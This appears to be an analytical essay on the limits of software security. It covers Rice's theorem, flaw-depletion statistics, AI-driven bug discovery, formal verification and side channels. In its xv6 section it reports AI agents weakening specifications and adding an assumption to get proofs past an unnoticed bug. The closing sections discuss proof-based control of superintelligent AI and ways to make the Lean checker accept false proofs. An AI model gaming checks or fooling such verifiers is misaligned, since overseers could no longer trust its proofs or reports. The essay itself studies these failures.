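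The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case. If such a procedure existed, it could be used to write a program D that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

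Now suppose that somebody had a perfect leak detector. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, they could write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run P on x, and discard anything it prints.
2. Print the password.

Q reaches the second step, and so leaks the password, exactly when P stops on x. By testing Q for leaks, the detector would determine whether P stops on x. The same trick would work for any program and any input, so the detector would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

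The general proof considers a program that runs forever and never prints anything. If this program lacks the property, the second step of Q becomes to behave like some program that has it. If this program has the property, the second step becomes to behave like some program that lacks it. Either way, anyone who could test Q for the property would know whether P stops. Yampolskiy quotes a version by Alfonseca and colleagues in which the second step harms people. It shows that no procedure can identify every harmful program.

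The theorem applies to any mind that works by computation, however intelligent. A superintelligent defender could not build the detector, nor could a superintelligent attacker build a machine that decides, for every program, whether it has a security hole.

The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is secure. A program that prints "no" and stops, whatever the user types, never prints a password such as "k7#Tq". A designer can also use a checker that may answer "not sure", and write a program that it accepts. Such a checker might accept only programs that cannot open the password file, and reject all others, including many harmless ones. It would reject Q, but nobody needs a program like Q.

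A few programs cannot be proved secure even if they are. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and print the password if it finds one. This program is secure if the axioms are consistent. But Kurt Gödel proved that if such axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so no sound proof from them can show that the program is secure. Designers can avoid this problem by not writing such programs.

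Rice's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could follow every path through them and see whether any leads to a leak. This is impractical, since even 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10^301 states.

Yampolskiy accepts that designers can choose a program with the properties they want. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that people would have no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that fortunately this is not their task. Yampolskiy thinks that in practice it will be their task. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, attracts more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there perhaps 100. He infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first AGI. If they were ten times as productive as their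 colleagues, the chance would be about 9%, leaving a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

Workshop attendance is weak evidence about who will build AGI. Even if Yampolskiy's figure were right, an AI that careless people build would still be one particular program, so Rice's theorem would not show that proving it safe is impossible, though it might be hopelessly difficult.

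### How much risk is left

Certainty about the world is still impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof about a physical machine depends on our current understanding of physics and may lose its relevance when that understanding changes. He also quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who observes that nobody can be 100% certain that a formal argument contains no errors. Researchers have found flaws even in software that came with a proof. A more intelligent designer would make fewer mistakes, but could not rule out having made one.

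These doubts limit the confidence that a proof can give. If A stands for everything the proof takes for granted, including its own correctness, then

P(breach) ≤ P(A is false) + P(breach, if A is true)

A proof of perfect security makes the last term zero. If there is one chance in 1,000 that A is false, the defender can conclude that the risk is at most one in 1,000. The true risk may be far lower, since a false assumption doesn't always let an attacker in, but the proof alone can't show that. To claim a risk of one in a trillion from the proof alone, the defender would have to be that sure of its assumptions about the chip, the staff and the laws of physics.

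How much risk is acceptable depends on what is at stake. A commenter on the LessWrong post *security mindset and the logistic success curve* had worked for a consulting company and seen how badly some large firms prevent fraud, but doubted that the firms were making a mistake. Fraud costs them a tiny fraction of their yearly spending, and although losses a hundred times as large would put them out of business, such losses seem unlikely.

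Yampolskiy replies that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But people already live with other extinction risks, including a risk from natural disasters that Ord put at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and a machine with a one-in-a-trillion risk would add almost nothing. The arguments against perfect security apply equally to a system with a one-in-ten chance of a breach each year and to one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Over a thousand years, the first system is almost certain to suffer a breach, while the second has about a one-in-a-billion chance.

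## Whether a system's flaws can be used up

Buterin expects that developers with a good enough bug finder will leave attackers nothing to find, while Yampolskiy expects attackers always to find another way in. They disagree partly about how quickly searching uses up a program's flaws, which people can measure. If the flaws run out, a defender who searches hard enough will eventually win. If they outlast any search the defender can carry out, even an attacker with modest resources can expect to find one the defender missed.

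### A million equal flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) argued that the attacker has the advantage. He imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. His day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of commercial evaluation laboratories, which give him ten million hours of testing a year.

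Suppose that a flaw takes M hours to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up in any hour. It escapes one hour of testing with probability 1 − 1/M, and it escapes H hours with probability (1 − 1/M)^H, which is very close to e^(−H/M) when M is large. A defender who tests for H hours therefore finds it with probability

1 − e^(−H/M)

Paddy has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular bug in a year, but there are a million bugs, so he finds one on average. Brian does 10,000 times as much work and finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that they include Paddy's, the one that matters, is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require ten times the hours he gave Brian, but his conclusion that Brian will probably miss Paddy's bug still holds.

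Anderson concluded that a moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex, as long as it has enough flaws for statistics to apply. But his formula also shows how much testing would change the result:

| Brian's hours of testing | Flaws left, on average | Time Paddy then needs to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 990,000 | about 1 year |
| 1 billion | 368,000 | about 2.7 years |
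| 10 billion | 45 | about 22,000 years |
| 20 billion | 0.002 | almost certainly nothing to find |

Brian would need a thousand years to do ten billion hours of testing. Greater intelligence could shorten this by making each hour more productive. If a new tool cut M from a billion hours to a million, Brian would have only about 45 flaws left after one year. If Paddy had the same tool, he would find about 1,000 flaws in that year, but there would be a 96% chance that Brian had found all of them by the end of it.

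Anderson considered other ways the defender might overcome the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy can still succeed with a hundred volunteers, or a grey market where he can swap discoveries. A single change might remove a whole class of bugs. For example, a new compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, might prevent one common kind of memory error. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for them to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and companies compete for the developers who write them.

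### Easy flaws and hard ones

Real flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find. The formula above suggests that failures should become exponentially rarer with testing, but a review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the chance of a failure on test number t falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing.

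Suppose a flaw turns up E times per hour on average, so that it takes about 1/E hours to find. After t hours of testing, it can cause failures only if it has survived, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is E × e^(−Et). This is tiny for flaws that are easy to find, because testers have almost certainly removed them, and for very hard ones, because hardly anything triggers them. The contribution is largest when E = 1/t, so after 1,000 hours most failures come from flaws that take around 1,000 hours to find, and after a million hours they come from flaws that take around a million.

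Now suppose the program has about as many flaws that take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find as flaws that take between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on up the scale. As testers finish one batch, another of the same size takes its place as the main cause of failures. The number of flaws with rates between E and E + dE is then (k/E) dE, and adding up their contributions gives

∫ (k/E) × E × e^(−Et) dE = k/t

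Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. If the flaws were all equal, as Anderson assumes, going from 10 billion hours of testing to 20 billion would cut the rate by a factor of about 22,000.

Brady and colleagues argue that large systems typically improve this slowly whenever the number of tests is well above the initial number of bugs and well below the number of possible inputs. They show that the failure rate cannot exceed k/t. Their argument that it stays close to this limit is looser, and Anderson's example of a million equal flaws is a counterexample, because the failure rate there eventually falls much faster. How fast a real program improves therefore depends on how its flaws are spread. The IBM data fit the even spread for the harder bugs, but not for the easiest ones.

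In a program of this kind, a defender's lead gives much less protection. If the defender has tested for t hours, an attacker of equal skill who searches for a further a hours will find k × ln(1 + a/t) flaws on average. With k = 10, an attacker who searches for as many hours as the defender is almost certain to find a flaw. The chance falls to about 10% with a hundredth of the defender's hours, and to about 1% with a thousandth. The defender can make a breach unlikely by testing for far longer than the attacker searches, but each further tenfold reduction in the risk requires ten times as much testing.

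An attacker may also look in different places from the defenders. Brady and colleagues observe that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress and then runs into diminishing returns, but a new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. The first team's results are a poor guide to how the program will behave for someone who uses it differently.

### New code brings new flaws

All this assumes that the program stays the same while people test it, but most programs keep changing. Suppose that 99% of a program has had a million hours of testing and the remaining 1% is new code that has had a thousand. If the two parts were equally good to begin with, the k/t rule implies that the new 1% causes about 91% of the failures. Brady and colleagues draw the same lesson for developers who build programs from well-tested components. The components help, but the code that joins them limits how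 reliable the result can be.

A program that keeps growing may never run out of flaws. If developers add 100 flaws a year and defenders remove a fifth of the existing ones each year, the number of flaws settles at 500. If defenders instead remove nine-tenths each year, it settles at about 111, most of them new. To get the number much lower, developers have to find the flaws before they release the code, as Buterin proposes, or stop changing it.

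Anderson explains why companies often do neither. When customers prefer the product that others already use, the first company to sell a product can capture most of the market, so it makes sense to ship early and fix the flaws in later versions.

### Counting the flaws people report

If searching depletes a program's flaws, the number of new reports about it should fall over time. In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for such a fall in a public index of vulnerabilities. He counted the flaws that came to light in each quarter after the release of four operating system versions: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 known flaws, and he found no clear downward trend in any of them.

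Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in released software, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Pooling all 1,391 flaws with usable dates produced a downward curve with a half-life of about two and a half years, but he thought this overestimated depletion. Programs released late in the period had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them, which made old flaws look scarce. He could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate, as if the supply were unlimited.

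The index often listed only recent versions as affected, which made many flaws look younger than they were. In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study, Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by reading the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced each of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already there when the period began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

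The depletion was slow, however. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the old flaws to be reported, and Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds had been reported by the end of the study. The exponential models that suit a fixed pool of similar flaws did not fit the data. Of the seven models they tried, only a logarithmic one fit acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls like 1/t, much as Brady and colleagues would expect.

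Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports might fall because flaws had become scarce, or because researchers had lost interest in an old program. A steady rate might hide depletion if more people were searching each year. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they would need to know how many people were searching, how long they spent and how skilled they were to distinguish between these explanations.

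Shi, Zou and colleagues later found the same slow improvement over a longer period. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The researchers concluded that both programs were becoming more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The gains seem to come from repairing old code rather than making fewer mistakes in new code.

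### Finding the same flaw twice

Another way to estimate how many flaws remain is to see how often two teams find the same one. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, returning it to the water and checking how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program and another, working independently, finds 100, of which 10 are on the first team's list. The first team has apparently found about a tenth of the flaws, which suggests a total of about 2,000. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams are more likely to find the easy ones.

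The US research institute RAND studied an unusual collection of more than 200 zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. According to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average between its private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a given year, outsiders found only about 5.7% of them.

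A defender who fixed everything the public found in a year would therefore have removed about one in eighteen of the flaws in such a collection. This somewhat supports Anderson's view that different testers find different bugs. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and perhaps unrepresentative. RAND also counted public disclosures, and a rival intelligence agency that found the same flaw would keep quiet. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive who sold zero-days said that in his experience they lasted closer to one year.

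Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap in public bug reports. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones, the lowest and highest rates they found. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. This may be because a new technique or newly released code leads several people to the same flaw at once. If so, some flaws are easy enough to find that they can be used up quickly, even while many hard ones remain.

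*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery to evaluate the programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It found that discovering and patching flaws clearly makes it harder for attackers to find others. This is evidence against Rescorla's suspicion that such work achieves little, though it does not mean either browser is running out of flaws.

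### Claude Mythos Preview

All these studies cover periods when people did most of the searching for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft access to an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

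Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a company blog post, adds that the model flagged 23,019 flaws of all severities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed that 90.6% were real.

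The same post reports that Mozilla fixed 271 of the model's findings in a single release, Firefox 150. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 flaws over nine years, or about 181 a year, so if the two counts are comparable, the 271 fixes cover about a year and a half's worth of flaws. Firefox had already been through years of expert review and paid bug hunting. The improvement measured in earlier studies evidently did not mean the browser was nearly free of flaws. People had found many of the flaws that were easy for them to find, and the model, which searches differently, found more.

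Other software makers had fixed far less. Mostly Serious reports that when Anthropic published its technical account of the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. By May, Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the limit on progress. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will steadily shift its support towards these later steps.

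In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right about that, attackers may be able to find many of the same flaws with other models.

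Both sides of the argument would expect a much better searcher to find many flaws, so the totals are not enough to tell whether it found most of them or only the next batch. Searching the same code again with the same effort could help answer this, but neither Anthropic's totals nor the Firefox figure includes that comparison. Even a second search that found nothing would be ambiguous, because a model may keep missing the same flaws. It would be more convincing if a different, stronger model searched the repaired code and also found very little.

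### When both sides search harder

Attackers will have AI models too, so the outcome depends on which side gains more when both search harder. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment on both sides first favours attack and later defence. A small version of Anderson's example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 equally hard flaws, an attacker and a defender search it independently for the same number of hours, and the defender instantly fixes every flaw the defender finds. The attacker succeeds if they find at least one flaw that the defender missed.

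| Hours of search on each side | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 M | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 M | 1 | 63% |
| M | 23 | almost 100% |
| 5 M | 0.67 | 49% |
| 10 M | 0.005 | 0.5% |

When both sides search very little, the attacker usually finds nothing. With more effort, both start to find flaws, but usually different ones. Once both have searched for several times M, they have found nearly all the same flaws, and the attacker has nothing left to use. On this account, Anderson was describing the early part of the process and Buterin the end.

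The result requires a limited number of flaws that both sides can find with reasonable effort. If the flaws are spread evenly over many levels of difficulty, the attacker's expected number of discoveries is k × ln(1 + a/t), which depends only on the ratio of the attacker's hours to the defender's. Increasing both in proportion therefore helps neither side until testing reaches the hardest flaws in the program. New code can also keep the contest in its early stages indefinitely, and an attacker with a better tool may find flaws that the defender could not find in any number of hours.

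The defender also has to get the fixes installed. Rescorla notes that substantial numbers of machines stay vulnerable for months after a fix comes out, and that announcing a flaw tells attackers about it. He compared the harm from attacks after a public announcement, C_pub, with the extra harm if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, C_priv. If p is the chance that attackers would ever find the flaw on their own, announcing it reduces the expected harm only when

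p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a tenth as much harm as public ones, the announcement is worthwhile only if p is above 91%. If machines instead update themselves within hours, so that public attacks do only a tenth as much harm as secret ones, p only has to be above 9%. Faster patching can therefore make finding a flaw beneficial rather than harmful.

A surge in discoveries makes the delay more dangerous. If defenders announce 100 flaws a year in a program and users take 36 days on average to install each fix, a typical machine has about 10 publicly known flaws at any moment. If AI raises the number to 1,000 a year and users install fixes no faster, it has about 100. That number will fall again if the supply of flaws runs low, but until then a program can be easier to attack than before, even if it is on its way to becoming very secure.

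## What a mathematical proof of security guarantees

Searching for flaws, however long it goes on, cannot show that none are left. A mathematical proof can, at least for flaws of a stated kind. In formal verification, a developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do, and proves that the program meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The result is always a conditional:

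*If the assumptions hold, the program has the specified property.*

A mathematical proof of security covers every possible input. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns one particular program. But an attacker may still get in if one of the proof's assumptions is false, or if the specified property is not quite the one the owner needed.

### Moving money between two accounts

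Suppose a bank uses a short program to move an amount x from one account to another:

1. Read the payer's balance, a, and the payee's balance, b.
2. If x is negative or greater than a, stop.
3. Set the payer's balance to a − x.
4. Set the payee's balance to b + x.

The bank specifies that a transfer must never change the total amount of money or leave an account below zero. The proof looks easy. After a payer with balance a sends x to a payee with balance b, the two balances add up to (a − x) + (b + x) = a + b, so the total is unchanged. The payer's balance is not negative because x is at most a, and the payee's balance has not gone down.

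A proof checker would reject this argument because it works only if the two accounts are different. If a customer with $100 transfers $30 to herself, step 3 sets her balance to $70 and step 4 sets it to $130, so she gains $30. A tester might never try this. Once the bank changes the program to stop when the two accounts are the same, the proof holds for every balance and every amount.

A thief can still empty anyone's account by ordering a transfer to his own. The total stays the same and no balance falls below zero, so the program meets its specification. The bank forgot to require that the account holder order the transfer, as the airline forgot to require payment for each flight. The bank can add this requirement and prove that the program meets it, but it then has to specify how the program recognizes the account holder. If a code sent by text message is enough, a thief who has taken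 over the customer's phone number can order the transfer without violating the specification.

The proof also treats balances as whole numbers with no upper limit, but many programs store numbers in a fixed number of bits. In one common 32-bit format, the largest number is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. If the bank counts cents in this format, a transfer that takes a balance above about $21.5 million turns it into a large debt. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but its assumption about numbers is false for the bank's program.

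### The record of seL4

Peterson and colleagues chose seL4, a verified kernel, as their best example. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4's developers have published both what they proved and what they assumed. They proved that the kernel's code, written in the language C, does what its specification describes and nothing else. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. For some versions, they also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it.

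Further proofs cover security directly. They show that a program running on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data, or block that program's access to resources, without authorization. This holds only if the system's builder sets the permissions correctly, because the kernel will not separate two programs that the builder has allowed to write to each other's memory.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The ARM version of the kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code, which the proof takes to be correct, along with about 1,200 lines that start the system. The hardware must work as its model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. Some devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor, and one that misbehaved could overwrite the kernel. For the proof to carry over to a system with such a device, its builder has to verify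 the software that drives the device as well.

According to the developers, nobody has found a departure from the specification in the kernel's 10,000 verified lines since they finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same years, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it. This contrast is good evidence for the proof because the verified and unverified code come from the same project. However, the developers counted the defects themselves, and a behaviour that the specification allows does not count as a defect even if users dislike it. The developers therefore still test the verified code to check that they specified what they intended.

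### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders who tested other verified programs found much the same pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for three years with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unverified front end, but about six years of processor time revealed none in its verified middle stages, where every other compiler had bugs.

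This is better evidence of CompCert's correctness than of its security, because the test programs were random rather than written by an attacker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, describes a test closer to an attack. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved it correct. A Claude agent then looked for flaws in the code, with the proofs and documentation removed and without being told that anyone had verified it. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual or malformed files and found no memory errors in the verified part.

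It did find two flaws outside that part. A 156-byte archive could crash the program if its header listed contents of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), because the unverified code that reads headers tried to reserve that much memory. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem covers only files the program itself has compressed, but an attacker will send a file they made themselves.

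The other flaw was in Lean, the language the agents used to write the program and the proofs. When a Lean program requests memory for a byte array of n bytes, Lean's supporting code reserves 24 + n bytes. The machine stores this sum in 64 bits, so the sum wraps around to zero at 2^64, and a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserves only 23. Data the program then reads in can overwrite the memory beyond those 23 bytes. The bank's proof has the same gap between whole numbers, which have no upper limit, and the numbers a machine stores, but here the gap was in code that every Lean program using such arrays relied on.

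*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several machines over a network, and found 16 bugs. Most were where the verified code met the unverified code that handles the network and the disk. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. These results suggest that an attacker should ignore the verified code and look for bugs where it meets unverified code. Verification leaves much less to attack, but what remains often handles input from strangers.

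In all these cases the deduction was sound, but a proof that only people have checked can also contain a mistake. The cipher AES handles only 16 bytes at a time. OCB2 is a mode of encryption, a method of applying such a cipher to longer messages so that nobody can read or alter them. Phillip Rogaway published it with a proof of security in 2004, and it became an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtains a single suitable encrypted message can forge another, and other researchers soon extended the attack to reading messages. Neither attack required breaking AES. The proof relied on a result about one component that holds only if the component is used in certain ways, and OCB2 did not always use it in those ways. A machine check would have required a proof of that condition. The error lasted fourteen years in a short design that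 experts had every reason to examine, so publication and review are a much weaker guarantee than a machine check.

### Leaks that the model leaves out

A program can meet its specification exactly and still reveal a secret through a side channel, as Bell's wartime mixer did. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives the example of a keypad whose 0, 1, 5 and 8 keys have worn away. If the code uses each of those digits once, a thief has 24 codes to try instead of 10,000.

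Computers leak in a similar way through the time they take. To sign a message m with the public-key scheme RSA, a computer raises m to the power of a secret key d and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. A quick method goes through the binary digits of d, squaring the running result at each one and also multiplying by m when the digit is 1. For d = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are:

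| Digit of the key | Operations | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start with m | m |
| 1 | square, multiply | m^3 |
| 0 | square | m^6 |
| 1 | square, multiply | m^13 |

An attacker who can time the whole calculation learns how many of the key's binary digits are 1. An attacker who connects an oscilloscope to a smartcard can see each multiplication in the card's power use and read off the key. A proof that the program computes m^d correctly would hold for both this program and a version that does not leak, so it does not rule out these attacks.

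The careful version always performs the multiplication and discards the result when it is not needed, so the running time no longer depends on the key. According to Cloudflare, measures like this prevent practically all timing attacks over a network. Power use is harder to hide, because a circuit uses more energy when it switches. For example, adding 64 to 127 flips more bits than adding 64 to 64. Programmers can split a secret at random into several parts and calculate on each separately. Even so, since 2016 attackers have used deep learning to extract keys from power measurements of systems protected this way.

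In 2018, researchers disclosed a leak of this kind in the processors of most computers. Fast processors predict which instructions will come next and carry them out early, discarding the results if the prediction is wrong. The Spectre attack exploits the traces that remain. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading from it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed, read a secret from beyond the end of the list, and use it to decide which other piece of memory to fetch. When the processor detects the mistake, it discards the secret, but the fetched piece stays in the cache, a small, fast memory, and the attacker can tell which piece it was by timing later reads. A proof that the program never reads outside the list is correct for the processor described in the models, which executes one instruction after another.

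Designers can extend the model once they know about a channel, but processors had been guessing in this way for about two decades before anyone published Spectre. The seL4 developers acknowledge that their proof of confidentiality does not cover timing and write that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

### Proofs against a superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) nevertheless consider proof the only reliable way to control an AI far more intelligent than its makers. They argue that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a simple machine can check one. People could therefore accept programs from an AI they do not trust, as long as each program comes with a proof that it is safe. Secure hardware would refuse to run any program without one, and drones,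 chip factories and the machines that make DNA would also check for a proof before acting.

Neural networks are too messy to verify easily, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automatic procedure turned what the network had learned into a short Python program, and his group used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. This is still far from producing a program that can do the work of a large AI model.

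They would have people write the formal specification, with help from AI. One specification they consider easy is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It would still permit a break-in with stolen credentials.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the threats are in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

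Dickson thinks most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone might require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise argues that such proofs are far beyond the state of the art, though it broadly supports using AI to write verified software.

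A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than its advocates had made. The advocates' examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI chip that provably works only in a given place or for a limited time. A machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list of forbidden ones without simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues, who call their version "guaranteed safe AI", ask for proofs relative to an explicit model of the world. Advocates also point out that designers can choose systems simple enough to verify, and that physicists understand the laws governing everyday matter very well. Critics answer that engineers still depend on measurements, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a complicated object from those laws.

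The commenter's reply works well for computer security, since the rules about who may read a file refer mostly to things inside the computer. It works less well for biology, because a machine that refuses every pathogen on a list may still make a new one. Dickson also points out that, even with a narrower specification, someone who receives a valid proof about a machine still has to check that their machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. The proof can't establish this, and inspecting every transistor may be impractical.

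### The falling cost of proofs

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, the main practical objection was the amount of work a proof took. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. By 2026, AI had greatly reduced that work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, in 102 days. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, many of them written by AI agents. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the two proofs cover different properties and the later project had better tools. After each change to the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, which is important for software that keeps changing.

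The xv6 proof also needs fewer assumptions about low-level code than seL4's, since it covers the code that starts the machine and all the assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich based it on the official model of the RISC-V processor. While working on the proof, they found ten bugs in the kernel. They also found that the processor model, which the proof assumes is correct, had a bug that would have let one core restore access to a piece of memory just after another core had withdrawn that access.

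The two researchers' main theorem limits what the system can print on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print "hello world" or one of several permitted errors, and nothing else. A machine that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system to check that it does respond. They did not prove that one program cannot obtain another's secret data.

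AI has helped less with deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich write that their agents often changed a specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing useful. One agent altered the kernel and added a new assumption to get past a bug it had not noticed. The researchers then kept specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which files they could change.

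A more serious problem emerged when the project seemed finished. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the machine restarts with a fresh copy of the original disk. A real machine restarts with the disk as it was at the moment of the crash. The proof was valid, but it did not show that files survive a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete. A proof checker could not have caught the problem, because it checks only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Someone who knows what the theorem is for has to judge whether it is the right one. Checking 1.6 million lines of proof takes people almost no effort, but they still have to read the theorem and its definitions very carefully.

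### Fooling the checker

Proofs from an untrusted AI are useful only if the checker rejects invalid ones. Lean is one of the most widely used checkers, and in 2026 people used AI models to find several ways to make it accept invalid proofs. The most damaging flaws let someone prove "False", a statement that is never true. Any statement follows logically from False, so a checker that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof that any given program is secure, whether or not it is.

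In July, Patrick Hulin found such a flaw with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The developers, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced it to a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. This flaw was worse because it also let false proofs get past the procedure that Lean recommended for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

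Lean's September release notes describe three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. One of them made a 32-bit counter overflow, much like the imaginary bank's balances. The security company Trail of Bits found a problem outside the kernel while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. In the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean marks a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of an error in a function that extracts parts of a text.

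None of this casts much doubt on proofs that people write in good faith. The September flaws, for instance, require deliberately constructed input. But Tegmark and Omohundro want to use checkers on proofs from an AI that may be hostile, where the danger is greatest. They are right that no intelligence can prove a false theorem, but an intelligent enough attacker may get a faulty checker to accept a supposed proof of one.

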